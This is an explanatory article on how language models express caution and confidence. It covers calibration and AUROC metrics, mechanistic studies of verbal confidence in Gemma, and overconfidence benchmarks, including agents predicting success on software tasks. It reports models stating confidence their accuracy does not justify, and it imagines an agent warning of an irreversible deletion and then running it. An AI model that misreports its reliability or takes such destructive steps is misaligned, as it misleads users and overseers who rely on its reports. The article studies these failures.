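# Why a language model's stated caution does not prevent errors in the same answer

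## Kinds of cautious wording and how to test them

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini, write fluent answers that are sometimes wrong, even when the same answer warns about possible mistakes. Suppose someone asks a chatbot when the Eiffel Tower opened and gets this reply: "I sometimes get dates wrong, so please check this, but the Eiffel Tower opened to the public in 1899." The tower opened in 1889, so the reply gave a wrong date despite accurately warning that it might.

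Safety-aware framing is a general name for wording that signals caution about a response's reliability or risks. A colleague who admits to being bad with dates has usually noticed some doubt about the date in question, and may well look it up before passing it on. Whether a language model's cautious wording reflects similar doubt or leads to similar checking is an empirical question, and the answer depends partly on how these models produce text.

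### How a model writes an answer

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step it computes a probability for every token that could come next, given the prompt and all the text so far. It then picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, write the probability of a whole answer as the product of these steps:

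P(answer | prompt) = p₁ × p₂ × … × p_T

Here p₂, for example, is the probability of the second token given the prompt and the first token, and T is the number of tokens. Three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 give an answer with probability 0.36. Longer answers tend to have lower probabilities because they are products of more factors, so researchers often take the T-th root, which is about 0.71 in this example.

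When the model in the example generated the date, its warning was already in the text and could shift the probabilities of the digits. But the generation loop has no step that checks a date in response to an earlier warning. A model that reasons at length before answering can write out such a check, but it also generates that text token by token.

A warning at the start of an answer cannot depend on the date the model writes later, but a rating at the end can. *CALIBER* (2026) makes this point about the position of confidence statements. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026), the model writes its reasoning, then the answer, and finally a confidence number that depends on both.

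Developers first train a model to predict text and then train it further on ratings of its answers. Some ratings come from people and others from automatic checks, such as a program that compares the answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution. In the plain automatic version that Wang and colleagues describe, a right answer scores 1 and a wrong answer scores 0, whether or not a caution appears next to it.

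### Five forms of caution

A standing disclaimer is a fixed notice that a company shows with every answer, such as "ChatGPT can make mistakes". *Google Gemini*, a page of Microsoft's design guidance, describes a similar notice in Gemini that the system can make mistakes and that users should double-check its responses. The model does not write this text, which is the same whether the answer is right or wrong.

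An in-response disclaimer is a general warning that the model writes into an answer, such as "this is not medical advice". Because the model writes it, how often it appears can change as models change. Morton's *AI chatbots aren't giving patients safety warnings for imaging exams* reports on a Stanford-led study that found medical disclaimers in answers about imaging exams became much rarer between 2022 and 2025.

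A hedge weakens commitment to a particular claim, as in "I think it was 1899" or "possibly 1899". Even among people, hedges have no precise meaning. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) cites experiments in which people used and understood the word "possible" for probabilities anywhere from 17% to 89%, with an average of 42%. People also hedge out of politeness, especially towards someone of higher status, so a model trained on human writing may have learned to use hedges for politeness as well as to express doubt.

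Stated confidence is the number or category a model gives when asked how likely its answer is to be right, such as "80% sure". Papers often call it verbal or verbalized confidence. It differs from two signals that an ordinary user never sees: the token probabilities described above and the agreement between answers when a researcher asks the model the same question many times. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (Terranova, Birch and Ross, 2026) measures all three separately, along with hedges, because a model can do well on one and badly on another.

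The last form is the named danger, a warning that identifies a specific harm. An answer about cleaning products may warn that mixing bleach and ammonia produces toxic gas. *Wrong with Confidence* (Sadi, Tasin and colleagues, 2026) looked for safety caveats of this sort in answers to 50 harmless questions on risky subjects. A warning can be correct and still not prevent the harm. For example, an AI agent (a model that can run commands or send messages by itself) might write "this deletes the folder and there is no backup" and then run the deletion.

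### From a warning to a prevented harm

For caution to prevent harm dependably, four links have to hold:

1. The model has information about its error. Some signal inside it differs between the answers it gets right and those it gets wrong.
2. Its words carry that information, so that cautious wording turns up more often, or more strongly, where the errors are.
3. Its decision uses the information. It declines to answer, which researchers call abstention, or it looks the fact up, changes the answer or stops before a risky action.
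4. The reader responds, by checking or rejecting the doubtful answer and accepting the sound one.

The opening example could have failed at any of them. The model may have had no internal signal that distinguished 1899 from a correct date. It may have had such a signal but would have written the same warning before any date. Or the warning may have expressed real doubt, but the model gave the date anyway and the user copied it into an essay.

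Separating information from decision follows an older distinction in psychology between monitoring, which is assessing one's own performance, and control, which is using that assessment to choose what to do next. *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026) organises its survey of the field around this distinction. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the evidence for monitoring and control is not equally strong, and a model may represent the quality of its answer without reliably acting on it. *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models* (Steyvers and Peters, 2025) distinguishes the information a model represents internally from what it expresses in words.

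*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) separates three stages in a reader's response: skepticism (recognising that an answer may need checking), verification (checking it against another source) and reliance (letting it affect a decision). Someone can be skeptical and never check, or check and miss the error. Reliance also differs from trust, which is an attitude. A person who distrusts a chatbot may still act on its answer because a deadline is close. Overreliance means accepting a wrong output, while appropriate reliance means accepting correct outputs and rejecting wrong ones.

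Different forms of caution depend on these links to different degrees. A standing disclaimer contains no information about the particular answer, so it can help only through the reader. A careful reader can sometimes catch an error in an answer that the model should have withheld. With an agent, there may be no one to catch the error in time, because the agent may have already deleted a folder when a person reads the warning about it.

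### Calibration and discrimination

Researchers test whether a model's caution is informative by comparing it with which answers were right and which were wrong. For example, a model might answer 100 questions, 70 of them correctly, and attach a signal of confidence or caution to each answer.

One property of the signal is calibration, the agreement between confidence and accuracy: answers given 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. The usual measure is expected calibration error, or ECE. Researchers sort the answers into groups with similar confidence and find the gap, in each group, between the average confidence and the share of right answers. They then average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

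ECE = sum over groups of (answers in group ÷ all answers) × |share right − average confidence|

An ECE of 0 is perfect.

The other property is discrimination, which is how well the signal separates right answers from wrong ones. It is usually measured by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains AUROC as a bet that a randomly drawn right answer has higher confidence than a randomly drawn wrong one. With 70 right and 30 wrong answers, there are 2,100 possible pairs. AUROC is how often the bet wins, counting a tie as half a win, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

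| Signal on the 100 answers | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| The same warning on every answer | Does not apply (no number) | 0.5 |
| "70% sure" on every answer | 0 | 0.5 |
| "95% sure" on every right answer, "90% sure" on every wrong one | 0.305 | 1 |

The universal warning ties all 2,100 pairs, so it scores the same as guessing. Marking every answer "70% sure" gets the same score. That label is perfectly calibrated, because 70% of the answers are right, but it doesn't help find the 30 errors.

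In the bottom row, the right answers have a gap of 0.05 and the wrong ones a gap of 0.90, so ECE = 0.70 × 0.05 + 0.30 × 0.90 = 0.305. This is poor calibration, and 0.27 of the total comes from overconfidence in the wrong answers. Someone who knew the pattern could still catch all 30 mistakes by rejecting every answer below 95%. ECE also depends on how answers are grouped, a weakness that Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense stress. If one group covers everything from 90% to 100%, its average confidence is 93.5% and its accuracy is 70%, so ECE falls to 0.235 although no answer has changed.

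Real models can show the same split between the two measures. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026) reports tests of models that answer questions about images, including Qwen2-VL. On clean images, Qwen2-VL's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.49, while its internal confidence had an AUROC of 0.92. The two signals looked alike on a calibration plot. The stated confidence hardly varied between answers, so it matched the model's high accuracy on average but did not identify individual errors.

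Researchers disagree about whether calibration or discrimination matters more. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider AUROC less useful in deployment because it ignores whether stated confidence matches actual accuracy. This is a fair concern for someone who sees a single answer marked "90% sure" and cannot know that this model is usually wrong when it says 90%. Such overconfidence is common in current systems. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) reports that, in one arm of its question-answering test, 72% of wrong answers from six labs' models came with a stated confidence of at least 80 out of 100, or about 50% under a provisional re-scoring. But a developer can correct badly scaled numbers afterwards, for example by relabelling 90% as "probably wrong". Relabelling cannot help when the signal is the same on every answer, so a warning meant to pick out errors needs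 discrimination first.

### Scoring words instead of numbers

Most cautions have no number attached. A hedge or a disclaimer is either there or absent, and for a yes/no flag of this kind AUROC takes a simple form, which Powers (2020), in *Evaluation*, gives in more general notation:

AUROC = (1 + share of errors flagged − share of right answers flagged) ÷ 2

The formula follows from scoring each pair in the bet as a win if only the wrong answer is flagged, a loss if only the right one is flagged, and otherwise a tie, which counts as half a win. Flagging everything gives (1 + 1 − 1) ÷ 2 = 0.5, the same as flagging nothing. A model that hedges on 24 of its 30 errors and 7 of its 70 right answers scores (1 + 0.8 − 0.1) ÷ 2 = 0.85. A model that hedges on all 30 errors and 21 right answers also scores 0.85, but its user has 51 answers to check instead of 31. Sadi and colleagues measured 0.56 for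 the hedging that five models produced unprompted.

To test cautious wording, researchers must decide what counts as a hedge. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) uses a word list that includes "might", "perhaps" and "unclear", and skips a match if a negation such as "not" appears within the three tokens before it. A list like that misses "1964 is what comes to mind", which is among the examples in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026), where a language model extracts the hedges.

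Sadi and colleagues had two human raters sort wording into three levels: hedged ("I think", "might"), qualified ("likely", "generally", and any plain statement by default) and assertive ("definitely"). The raters' agreement was initially only 0.498 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They reread the definitions, repeated the scoring and reached 1.0. The levels are therefore workable, but raters need to study the definitions to apply them consistently.

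To measure calibration, researchers must also assign a number to each cautious phrase. In *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025), five people rated how confident sentences sounded on a scale from 0 to 100, and their ratings of "If I recall correctly, it might have been 26 October 2021" ranged from 45 to 65. Terranova and colleagues instead asked annotators for a lower and an upper bound, which were about 23 percentage points apart on average for English phrases. An expected calibration error (ECE) computed from hedges therefore depends partly on how the researchers turned words into numbers.

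A test also needs a rule for what counts as an error. A long answer with a dozen claims can't be scored as simply right or wrong, so most tests use short factual questions. Scoring can still go wrong with these. Sadi and colleagues removed a key detail from some of their questions, and many replies asked for it, with wording such as "I'm not sure which team you're referring to". Both raters had marked such replies as wrong answers, so their high agreement hid the problem. The researchers later recoded 247 replies as abstentions. Otherwise, hedges could have looked better at marking errors than they are, because "I'm not sure" would have counted as a warning about a mistake the model never made.

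## How a model produces a confidence rating

When a user asks a chatbot how sure it is, the model generates the rating token by token, like the rest of its text. The rating might reflect some evaluation of the answer, or it might just be the kind of number that people tend to write after an answer like that. Researchers can investigate this in open models, where they can inspect and change the internal computations.

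A language model processes text in layers. At each token, every layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, and passes it to the next layer. A mechanism called attention lets the computation at one token use activations from earlier tokens, but never from later ones. The last layer's activations at the final token determine the probabilities for the next token.

### Two hypotheses

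*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) compares two accounts of how a model produces a confidence rating. Under the just-in-time hypothesis, the model assesses its confidence only when prompted for a rating, by going back over the question and its answer. Under the cached retrieval hypothesis, the model automatically evaluates its answer as it writes, stores the result in its activations and retrieves it if a rating is needed.

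Researchers at Google DeepMind mainly studied the company's Gemma 3 27B, an open model with 62 layers. Gemma first answered trivia questions. A second prompt then showed it each question with its own answer, followed by a line break and instructions to choose one of ten ratings, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". The prompt ended with "Confidence:", so Gemma wrote the rating next. These ratings were moderately informative about whether its answers were correct, with an AUROC of 0.71.

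The experiments focus on two tokens: the line break just after the answer and the final colon, where the model has to produce the rating. The rating instructions come after the line break, and attention only runs backwards, so the activations at the line break can't depend on the instructions. If those activations influence the rating, the model evaluated the answer before it was asked to.

### The experiments on Gemma

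In the steering experiment, the researchers separately averaged the activations for 25 answers that Gemma had given very high confidence ratings and 25 that it had given very low ones. They used the difference between the averages as a "high-confidence" direction. Adding this direction to the activations at the line break raised Gemma's ratings, and subtracting it lowered them, with the strongest effect in layers 21 to 25. Steering also worked at the final colon, but in layers 30 to 35. It had no effect at the token right after the line break. The just-in-time hypothesis predicts no effect at the line break, since there would be no confidence there to change.

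The researchers used patching to test whether the line break holds enough information to restore a rating. They replaced the answer tokens with averages from other answers, which dropped high ratings to the lowest class. They then put back the original activations at one token in one layer. Doing this at the line break in layer 25 recovered 24% of the lost confidence, while doing it at the next token recovered none. Full recovery was unlikely because the scrambled answer still affected every other token. In the reverse test, overwriting the line break's activations with an average partly disrupted the ratings.

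These results don't rule out that the line break only stores a summary of the answer, which the model judges later. To test this, the researchers took the line-break activations from a question with a low rating and inserted them into one with a high rating. The rating fell, even though the second question and its answer stayed the same. The opposite swap raised the rating. Both changes were larger than those caused by swapping between questions with similar ratings. If the line break held only a summary of the other answer, the rating should not have risen, because that answer would not fit the new question.

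The last experiment blocked attention between chosen tokens. Blocking the final colon from attending to the question or the answer changed the rating in about 10% of cases, no more than blocking an irrelevant token did. Blocking the colon from attending to the line break changed about 21% of ratings, and the effect peaked in layers 30 to 36. Blocking the line break from attending to the answer changed about 20% of ratings, in layers 22 to 28.

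Together the experiments suggest that information passes from the answer to the line break, and from there to the rating. Steering and patching show that the line break influences the rating, and the swaps make it unlikely that this influence comes only from the answer being stored there. The blocking results indicate that the model does not compute the rating afresh at the colon. In each experiment that compared the two tokens, the line break affected the rating several layers earlier than the colon did.

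The blocking result is the weakest of these because the difference was modest, 21% against 10%, and appeared only with a shortened prompt. The original prompt had more than a hundred tokens of instructions between the line break and the colon, and cutting the direct link between them had no effect. Blocking every later token from attending to the line break did change 20% of ratings, so the information probably also travels through the instructions. Kumaran and colleagues regard retrieval as the dominant route but do not rule out others.

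The line break played a similar role on mathematics and multiple-choice questions, in the smaller Qwen 2.5 7B, and in Magistral Small, which reasons in writing before it answers. In Magistral, however, overwriting the line break alone had no effect, probably because information about confidence had also built up across the written reasoning.

### The evaluation comes after the answer

On this account, the evaluation draws on the answer's tokens, so it can't be complete until the model has written them. Steering at the answer's last token changed the rating, but steering at its first token or at the token before the answer did not.

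A low rating can therefore be a sound judgement of "1899" but come too late to keep it out of the response. When the format asks only for an answer and then a number, preventing the error takes an additional step. The model has to write something more, such as a correction, or a separate system has to withhold the answer.

A model's activations contain some information about its likely accuracy before it writes anything. In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) trained probes, which are simple formulas that predict a quantity from a model's activations. They used activations from the end of the prompt. In the base version of Qwen 2.5 7B, the probe's output had a correlation of 0.80 with how often the model answered a question correctly over repeated attempts.

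The model made little use of this information in its ratings. A second probe predicted the confidence that the model stated when asked only for a rating. Miao and Ungar compared the directions the two probes relied on, using a scale on which 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated, and the similarity stayed below 0.04. By a related measure, the two directions opposed each other when the model was asked for both an answer and a rating in one prompt. The accuracy probe measures how hard a question is for the model, whereas Gemma's ratings concerned a single answer. A model could therefore have an early signal of difficulty and still form its rating after answering.

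### What the rating tracks

Kumaran and colleagues tested whether Gemma's confidence ratings simply reflect the token probabilities of its answers. Six summaries of those probabilities, including the average and the lowest, together explained 10% of the variation in the ratings. Activations at the line break explained a further 38%. The researchers conclude that stated confidence reflects "automatic, sophisticated self-evaluation". But although stated confidence differs from token probability, it was slightly worse at finding errors on the same trivia test, with an AUROC of 0.71 compared with 0.75.

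Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, examined whether the rating is mainly an estimate of correctness. In the first stage of the study, a model answers a question and, in a separate prompt, rates its confidence in the answer. The prompts at this stage don't mention that it could withhold the answer. In the second stage, the model sees the question and its answer again and either commits, which sends the answer to a fictitious user, or abstains. Four models that answered without reasoning first (GPT-4o, Gemma 3, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3) took two multiple-choice tests, giving eight combinations of model and test.

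For comparison, Kumaran used the probability that each model assigned to its chosen option. Such probabilities are often too extreme, so he calibrated them on separate questions with a single number T. If s is the raw score that a model gives an option, then:

calibrated probability = e^(s of chosen option ÷ T) ÷ sum over all options of e^(s ÷ T)

For example, if two options score 2 and 0, the first has a probability of 0.88 at T = 1 and 0.73 at T = 2.

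The calibrated probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones with AUROCs of 0.62 to 0.80. Ratings in words had AUROCs of 0.53 to 0.65, at worst little better than guessing. These ratings predicted whether the model would later commit to an answer better than they predicted whether the answer was right. Kumaran found that the AUROC for the later decision exceeded the AUROC for correctness by a median of 0.13 for the ratings and 0.02 for the calibrated probabilities.

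That difference could arise mechanically. If a model withholds every answer it has rated below 70%, for example, its ratings predict its decisions perfectly, even if they predict correctness poorly. Kumaran therefore removed what the two signals share. He fitted a straight line that predicts the rating from the calibrated probability and kept the remainder, which is how far the rating lies above or below the line. He then did the same for the calibrated probability, predicting it from the rating. The table gives the average AUROC of each remainder over the eight combinations.

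| Signal after removing the shared part | Right or wrong answer | Later commitment or abstention |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.47 | 0.66 |
| Calibrated token probability | 0.69 | 0.63 |

The part of the rating that token probability does not explain did not help detect errors, but it did help predict whether the model would keep its answer. Kumaran concludes that stated confidence is better understood as a readout of "commit-readiness" than as a noisy estimate of correctness.

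The test shows that the rating and the later decision share something unrelated to correctness, but it can't show what that is. The same pattern would appear if a model misjudged its answer and used that judgment for both the rating and the decision. Kumaran's interpretation is compatible with this, since he accepts that a subjective estimate of correctness can be inaccurate and still count as confidence.

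Probes inside Gemma 4 gave a similar result. Just after the answer, before the model had seen the choice to commit or abstain, a probe predicted its later decision with an AUROC of 0.94, while a probe for whether the answer was correct reached only 0.66. At the end of the question, before the answer, the figures were 0.68 and 0.53. Kumaran also steered the model along the part of the stated-confidence direction that was independent of token probability. Steering towards low confidence made it abstain more often, so the internal state associated with the rating can influence later behaviour.

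The pattern also held in four reasoning models, including Gemini 3 Flash and Kimi K2. Their ratings predicted the later decision better than they predicted correctness in 15 of 16 combinations of model and test. But token probability was no longer clearly better than stated confidence at identifying errors. Stated confidence was better in four of the seven cases where Kumaran could compare the two. After a long chain of reasoning, a model often gives its final answer a probability close to 1, even if its reasoning raised doubts. For models that reason before answering, stated confidence may be the more useful signal despite its weaknesses.

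### How far the two papers agree

According to both papers, the model evaluates its answer just after giving it, and this evaluation contains information beyond token probability. Kumaran reports that stated confidence separates right from wrong answers better than chance. The papers differ mainly on what the additional information means. The first describes it as a richer evaluation of how well the answer fits the question, while the second finds that it follows the model's readiness to commit to an answer.

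The experiments behind the first claim did not test whether the extra content helps to find errors. The steering direction, for instance, came only from correct answers, so it could not show what distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. The two papers are therefore compatible. Gemma does seem to evaluate its answers without being asked, but its evaluations only partly reflect whether the answers are true.

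In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) gave five open models answers without identifying who had written them, and asked only for the probability that each was right. On average, the models rated a correct answer only 5.6 percentage points higher than a plausible wrong one, and in 46% of pairs they gave both the same probability. When a model had got a question wrong, it rated its own answer 4.4 points higher than another model's wrong answer and about as high as the correct one.

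*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) compares confidence ratings of the same answer when it appears in the model's message and in the user's. According to Kim and Kang's summary, chat models are more confident when the answer appears as their own.

The last step, turning an internal evaluation into a number, can introduce further error. In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) studied two models with 3 billion parameters each, much smaller than Gemma. In each model, they found a small set of components that pushes the rating up at the token just before the number. When they cut 3,000 of the more than 500,000 connections they had mapped, the models' preference for high numbers over low ones fell by about three quarters. These components responded to the answer largely regardless of whether it was right. The researchers located them using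 only confident errors for which substituting the true answer lowered the rating, so they may have missed other mechanisms.

Verbal and numerical expressions of confidence can also fail differently. In *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence*, Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi (2026) gave the small model Qwen3-4B short puzzles, such as which of three boxes contains a pencil. When the clues left the answer open, the model wrongly expressed certainty in 14% of cases when it replied in words, and in 80% when it gave a rating from 1 to 5, with any rating below 5 counted as uncertain. Amplifying 20 internal features associated with uncertainty corrected 32 of the 34 errors in words but only 1 of the 241 errors in numbers, so the same internal signal could make the model say "might" and still leave its rating at 5.

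### How measurement changes the comparison

An answer's token probability depends on the text before it, even though it looks more objective than stated confidence because researchers read it directly from the model. Kim and Kang measured the token probability of the same answer after three different prompts, keeping its stated confidence and correctness fixed. They made 20 comparisons across five models and four sets of questions.

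| Signal | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Token probability, after the question and "Answer:" | 0.568 |
| Token probability, with "Answer:" moved to the start of the model's reply | 0.549 |
| Token probability, after the prompt that produced the answer and its rating | 0.757 |
| Stated confidence | 0.702 |

Stated confidence looks clearly better than token probability when the probability is read after the plain question, but somewhat worse when it is read in the prompt that produced the answer. In 8 of the 20 comparisons, the prompt changed which signal was better, by more than chance could easily explain. Studies that reached opposite conclusions may therefore have measured token probability differently.

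Most of the change came from the instructions. Asking for a short answer, without also asking for a rating, was enough on average to remove the advantage of stated confidence. One plausible reason is that a model given a plain question tends to begin its reply with a full sentence. It may then assign a low probability to "1889" as the first word, even if it would have written "The Eiffel Tower opened in 1889".

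This problem matters less for Kumaran's comparison of models that answer without reasoning. Those models chose from listed options and were told to give only the option, and he read the probability at the point where they answered. In Kim and Kang's own multiple-choice test, changing the prompt moved the difference in AUROC by only 0.043 on average and never changed which signal was better. For free-text answers, the comparison means little unless researchers report the prompt.

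*Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) reports that stated confidence was worse calibrated than token probability on a multiple-choice test in African languages, but the two were about equally well calibrated in English.

The signals can also diverge within a single conversation. In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) measured these signals in Qwen2.5-7B as a user asked it to answer the same question again. Stated confidence fell and the token probability of the answer often rose, while accuracy stayed flat. A third signal, the probability the model assigns to "true" when asked whether its answer is true, barely changed. Tran argues that signals that respond so differently to the same conversation can't all be estimates of a single underlying confidence.

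## How stated confidence compares with accuracy

On average, most language models state more confidence than their accuracy justifies, but the gap depends heavily on how hard the questions are, and on easy questions the models often state too little. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) measured this gap in 11 models from 2024 and 2025 in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*. They preregistered the study, committing to a set of analyses in advance, which makes it harder to report only the convenient results.

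The models answered questions from six sets and gave a probability that each answer was right. Their average confidence was 88%, while 79% of the answers were right. The table shows average confidence and accuracy on four of the sets for GPT-4o, a chat model, and o3, a reasoning model.

| Question set | GPT-4o: confidence / accuracy | o3: confidence / accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Science trivia | 92% / 97% | 83% / 98% |
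| Reading comprehension | 79% / 93% | 76% / 98% |
| True-or-false trivia | 93% / 85% | 83% / 86% |
| Logic puzzles from a law school test | 86% / 36% | 82% / 97% |

GPT-4o was 50 percentage points overconfident on the logic puzzles and 14 points underconfident on reading comprehension. The other models were also mostly underconfident on reading comprehension and science trivia. o3 was underconfident on all four sets.

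### The LifeEval test

These sets differ in subject and format as well as difficulty. Michael and colleagues built LifeEval to vary difficulty alone. For example, the model predicts how old an American man who has reached 25 will be when he dies. It also gives the probability that its guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth.

US life tables supply the true probability. For a guess g and a margin of r years:

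true probability = sum over ages i from g − r to g + r of (chance of reaching age i) × (chance of dying at age i, having reached it)

The first factor takes the person's sex and current age into account. A wider margin makes the question easier without changing its subject.

With a margin of one year, the models' average confidence was 34.2%, but their guesses had a 9.6% chance of being right. With a margin of 20 years, their average confidence was 80.5% and their guesses had a 92.0% chance of being right. People show the same pattern of overconfidence on hard questions and underconfidence on easy ones, which psychologists call the hard-easy effect.

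### How difficulty alone can produce the pattern

A model can show this effect without being overconfident overall. Suppose a test has equal numbers of easy questions, which a model gets right 95% of the time, and hard ones, which it gets right 45% of the time. If the model can't distinguish them, it might rate every answer at 70%, its overall accuracy. It would then be 25 points underconfident on the easy questions and 25 points overconfident on the hard ones. If it could partly distinguish them, it might rate its easy answers at 80% and its hard ones at 60%. It would still be underconfident on the easy questions and overconfident on the hard ones, but by 15 points each.

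Random noise in the ratings has a similar effect, because it weakens the connection between confidence and difficulty. LifeEval's results fit this account. The true probability rose by 82 points between the narrowest and widest margins, while stated confidence rose by only 46.

The account explains why the gap changes with difficulty, but not why some models' confidence ratings are too high overall. On LifeEval, the six chat models averaged 66.5% confidence and 52.8% accuracy, while the five reasoning models averaged 53.5% and 54.2%. Michael and colleagues suggest that models may lack relevant knowledge without any sign that it is missing, and that training on human ratings may reward a confident tone.

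*Beyond Confidence* (2026) reports the same dependence on difficulty in 12 models, all of which had a larger gap between confidence and accuracy on hard tasks than on standard ones. The gap for a GPT model grew from 11 to 37 points, and a Claude model went from 3 points underconfident to 20 points overconfident. A model's measured overconfidence therefore depends on the difficulty of the test as well as on the model.

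### Comparing models with different accuracy

The same questions can be easy for one model and hard for another, which complicates any ranking. ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, tested 15 recent models on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions. They used the Brier score, which counts a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0:

Brier score = average of (confidence − outcome)²

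The Brier score is the average squared difference between stated confidence and the outcome, which counts as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. An answer given with 90% confidence scores 0.01 if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong. A model gets its best expected score by stating the probability it actually assigns to being right. Someone who guesses at random among four options and always says "25%" would score 0.1875 on average.

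Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103. A volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105, although one person is a weak human baseline. Claude Opus 4.6 was somewhat underconfident in all four question categories, including mathematics and facts that no model could know. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of the newest models in the test, had the worst score, 0.367. Perfectly calibrated ratings have an expected score of at most 0.25, so this model was clearly miscalibrated.

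Five of the 15 models had worse Brier scores than the random guesser, but that alone doesn't show poor calibration, because the score also depends on accuracy and on how well a model can tell its right answers from its wrong ones. A model that gets 70% of its answers right and states 70% confidence in each is perfectly calibrated, but it scores 0.21, where a perfect score is 0.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* that expected calibration error (ECE) depends on a model's accuracy as well as its stated confidence. Suppose two models rate every answer at 90%, but one gets 80% right and the other 50%. The first has an ECE of 0.10 and a Brier score of 0.17, while the second has an ECE of 0.40 and a Brier score of 0.41, even though both assign confidence in the same way.

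Yang and colleagues propose three ways to compare models at equal accuracy:

- **Instance-aligned:** keep only the questions that both models got right or both got wrong.
- **Distribution-aligned:** keep every question but reweight the more accurate model's answers. To bring a model from 80% to 50% accuracy, each right answer counts 0.5 ÷ 0.8 = 0.625 times and each wrong one 0.5 ÷ 0.2 = 2.5 times.
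- **Candidate-aligned:** pool the two models' answers and have each model rate all of them.

They applied these methods to open models from the Qwen, Llama and GPT-OSS families, comparing large models with small ones and reasoning modes with non-reasoning modes. In 72% of 120 comparisons, at least one method reversed the ranking given by ordinary expected calibration error (ECE). The calibration advantage of larger models also shrank markedly, which suggests that much of it came from their higher accuracy.

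A reversal doesn't prove that the original ranking was wrong, though. Suppose model A gets 80% of its answers right and rates each at 80%, while model B gets 50% right and rates each at 60%. Model A is perfectly calibrated, and model B has an ECE of 0.10. Reweighting model A to 50% accuracy raises its ECE to 0.30 and puts it behind model B, even though users could rely on model A's ratings as given. The ordinary ECE is more relevant to someone deciding how far to believe a particular model. The controlled comparison is useful for examining whether a better score reflects a difference in how models assign confidence. AUROC, which measures discrimination, avoids this problem because the reweighting doesn't change it.

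### Whether reasoning improves calibration

LifeEval allows a fairly clean comparison of calibration between reasoning and chat models, because their accuracy was almost the same. The reasoning models had an average expected calibration error of 0.037, compared with 0.150 for the chat models. The correlation between stated confidence and the true probability was 0.94 for reasoning models and 0.48 for chat models.

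Some of the reasoning models may have memorised the life tables. Michael and colleagues used another model to check the written reasoning for signs of this. It found strong evidence in about 71% of responses from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro and in 50% of those from o3. It found almost none in responses from Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4, which still had lower ECEs than every chat model, so memorisation is unlikely to explain all of the reasoning models' advantage.

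The advantage did not hold on every task. In one set, the models rated their confidence in supplied answers that the prompt presented as their own. Of these answers, 52% were correct. Claude Sonnet 4's average confidence was 96%, the highest of all 11 models, while o3's was 54%. The prompt for this set, unlike the others, did not ask for written reasoning.

In ConfidenceBench, GPT-5's Brier score improved from 0.141 with low reasoning effort to 0.117 with standard effort, but was slightly worse, at 0.121, with high effort. Because the score also rewards accuracy, the improvement may have come partly from better answers. Yang and colleagues found the same difficulty when they compared reasoning and non-reasoning modes. In some settings, controlling for accuracy reversed as many as 60% of the rankings for stated confidence.

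### Predicting success on longer tasks

So far, the models have all rated their confidence after answering. An agent also needs to judge, before it starts or while it can still stop, whether it will succeed. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) tested whether models can do this on programming tasks.

Researchers first asked Llama, GPT and Claude models to predict their success on 1,140 short Python tasks. Every model overestimated how many it would solve, but most did better than chance at predicting which ones. More capable Claude models were less overconfident, while the Llama and GPT models showed no such trend. The researchers switched off reasoning for this experiment so that a model could not solve the task before making its prediction.

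For longer tasks, the researchers used SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software problems. Five OpenAI and five Claude models worked on 499 of these, with up to 70 tool calls each, such as reading a file or running a test. After every call, the model estimated its chance of success. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, although the researchers had expected the estimates to improve as the models gathered more information about each task. Only GPT-4o, the weakest model in this experiment, became substantially less overconfident.

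The Sonnet models' AUROC rose at first and then fell below its starting value. Their confidence grew quickly on tasks they went on to solve, which at first separated those tasks from the ones they would fail. But their confidence also grew slowly on the tasks they would fail, until the difference disappeared. AUROC rose during the work for all the OpenAI models except GPT-5.1 with reasoning. Overall, the four reasoning configurations did no better than the others, and some did worse.

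Asking the models to reflect on their submitted work and give a final rating was more useful. The AUROC of several Sonnet models improved significantly at this step, which fits the evidence from Gemma that a model's evaluation draws on an answer it has already written. However, only four of the ten models, all from OpenAI, ended with a significantly higher AUROC than at the first step.

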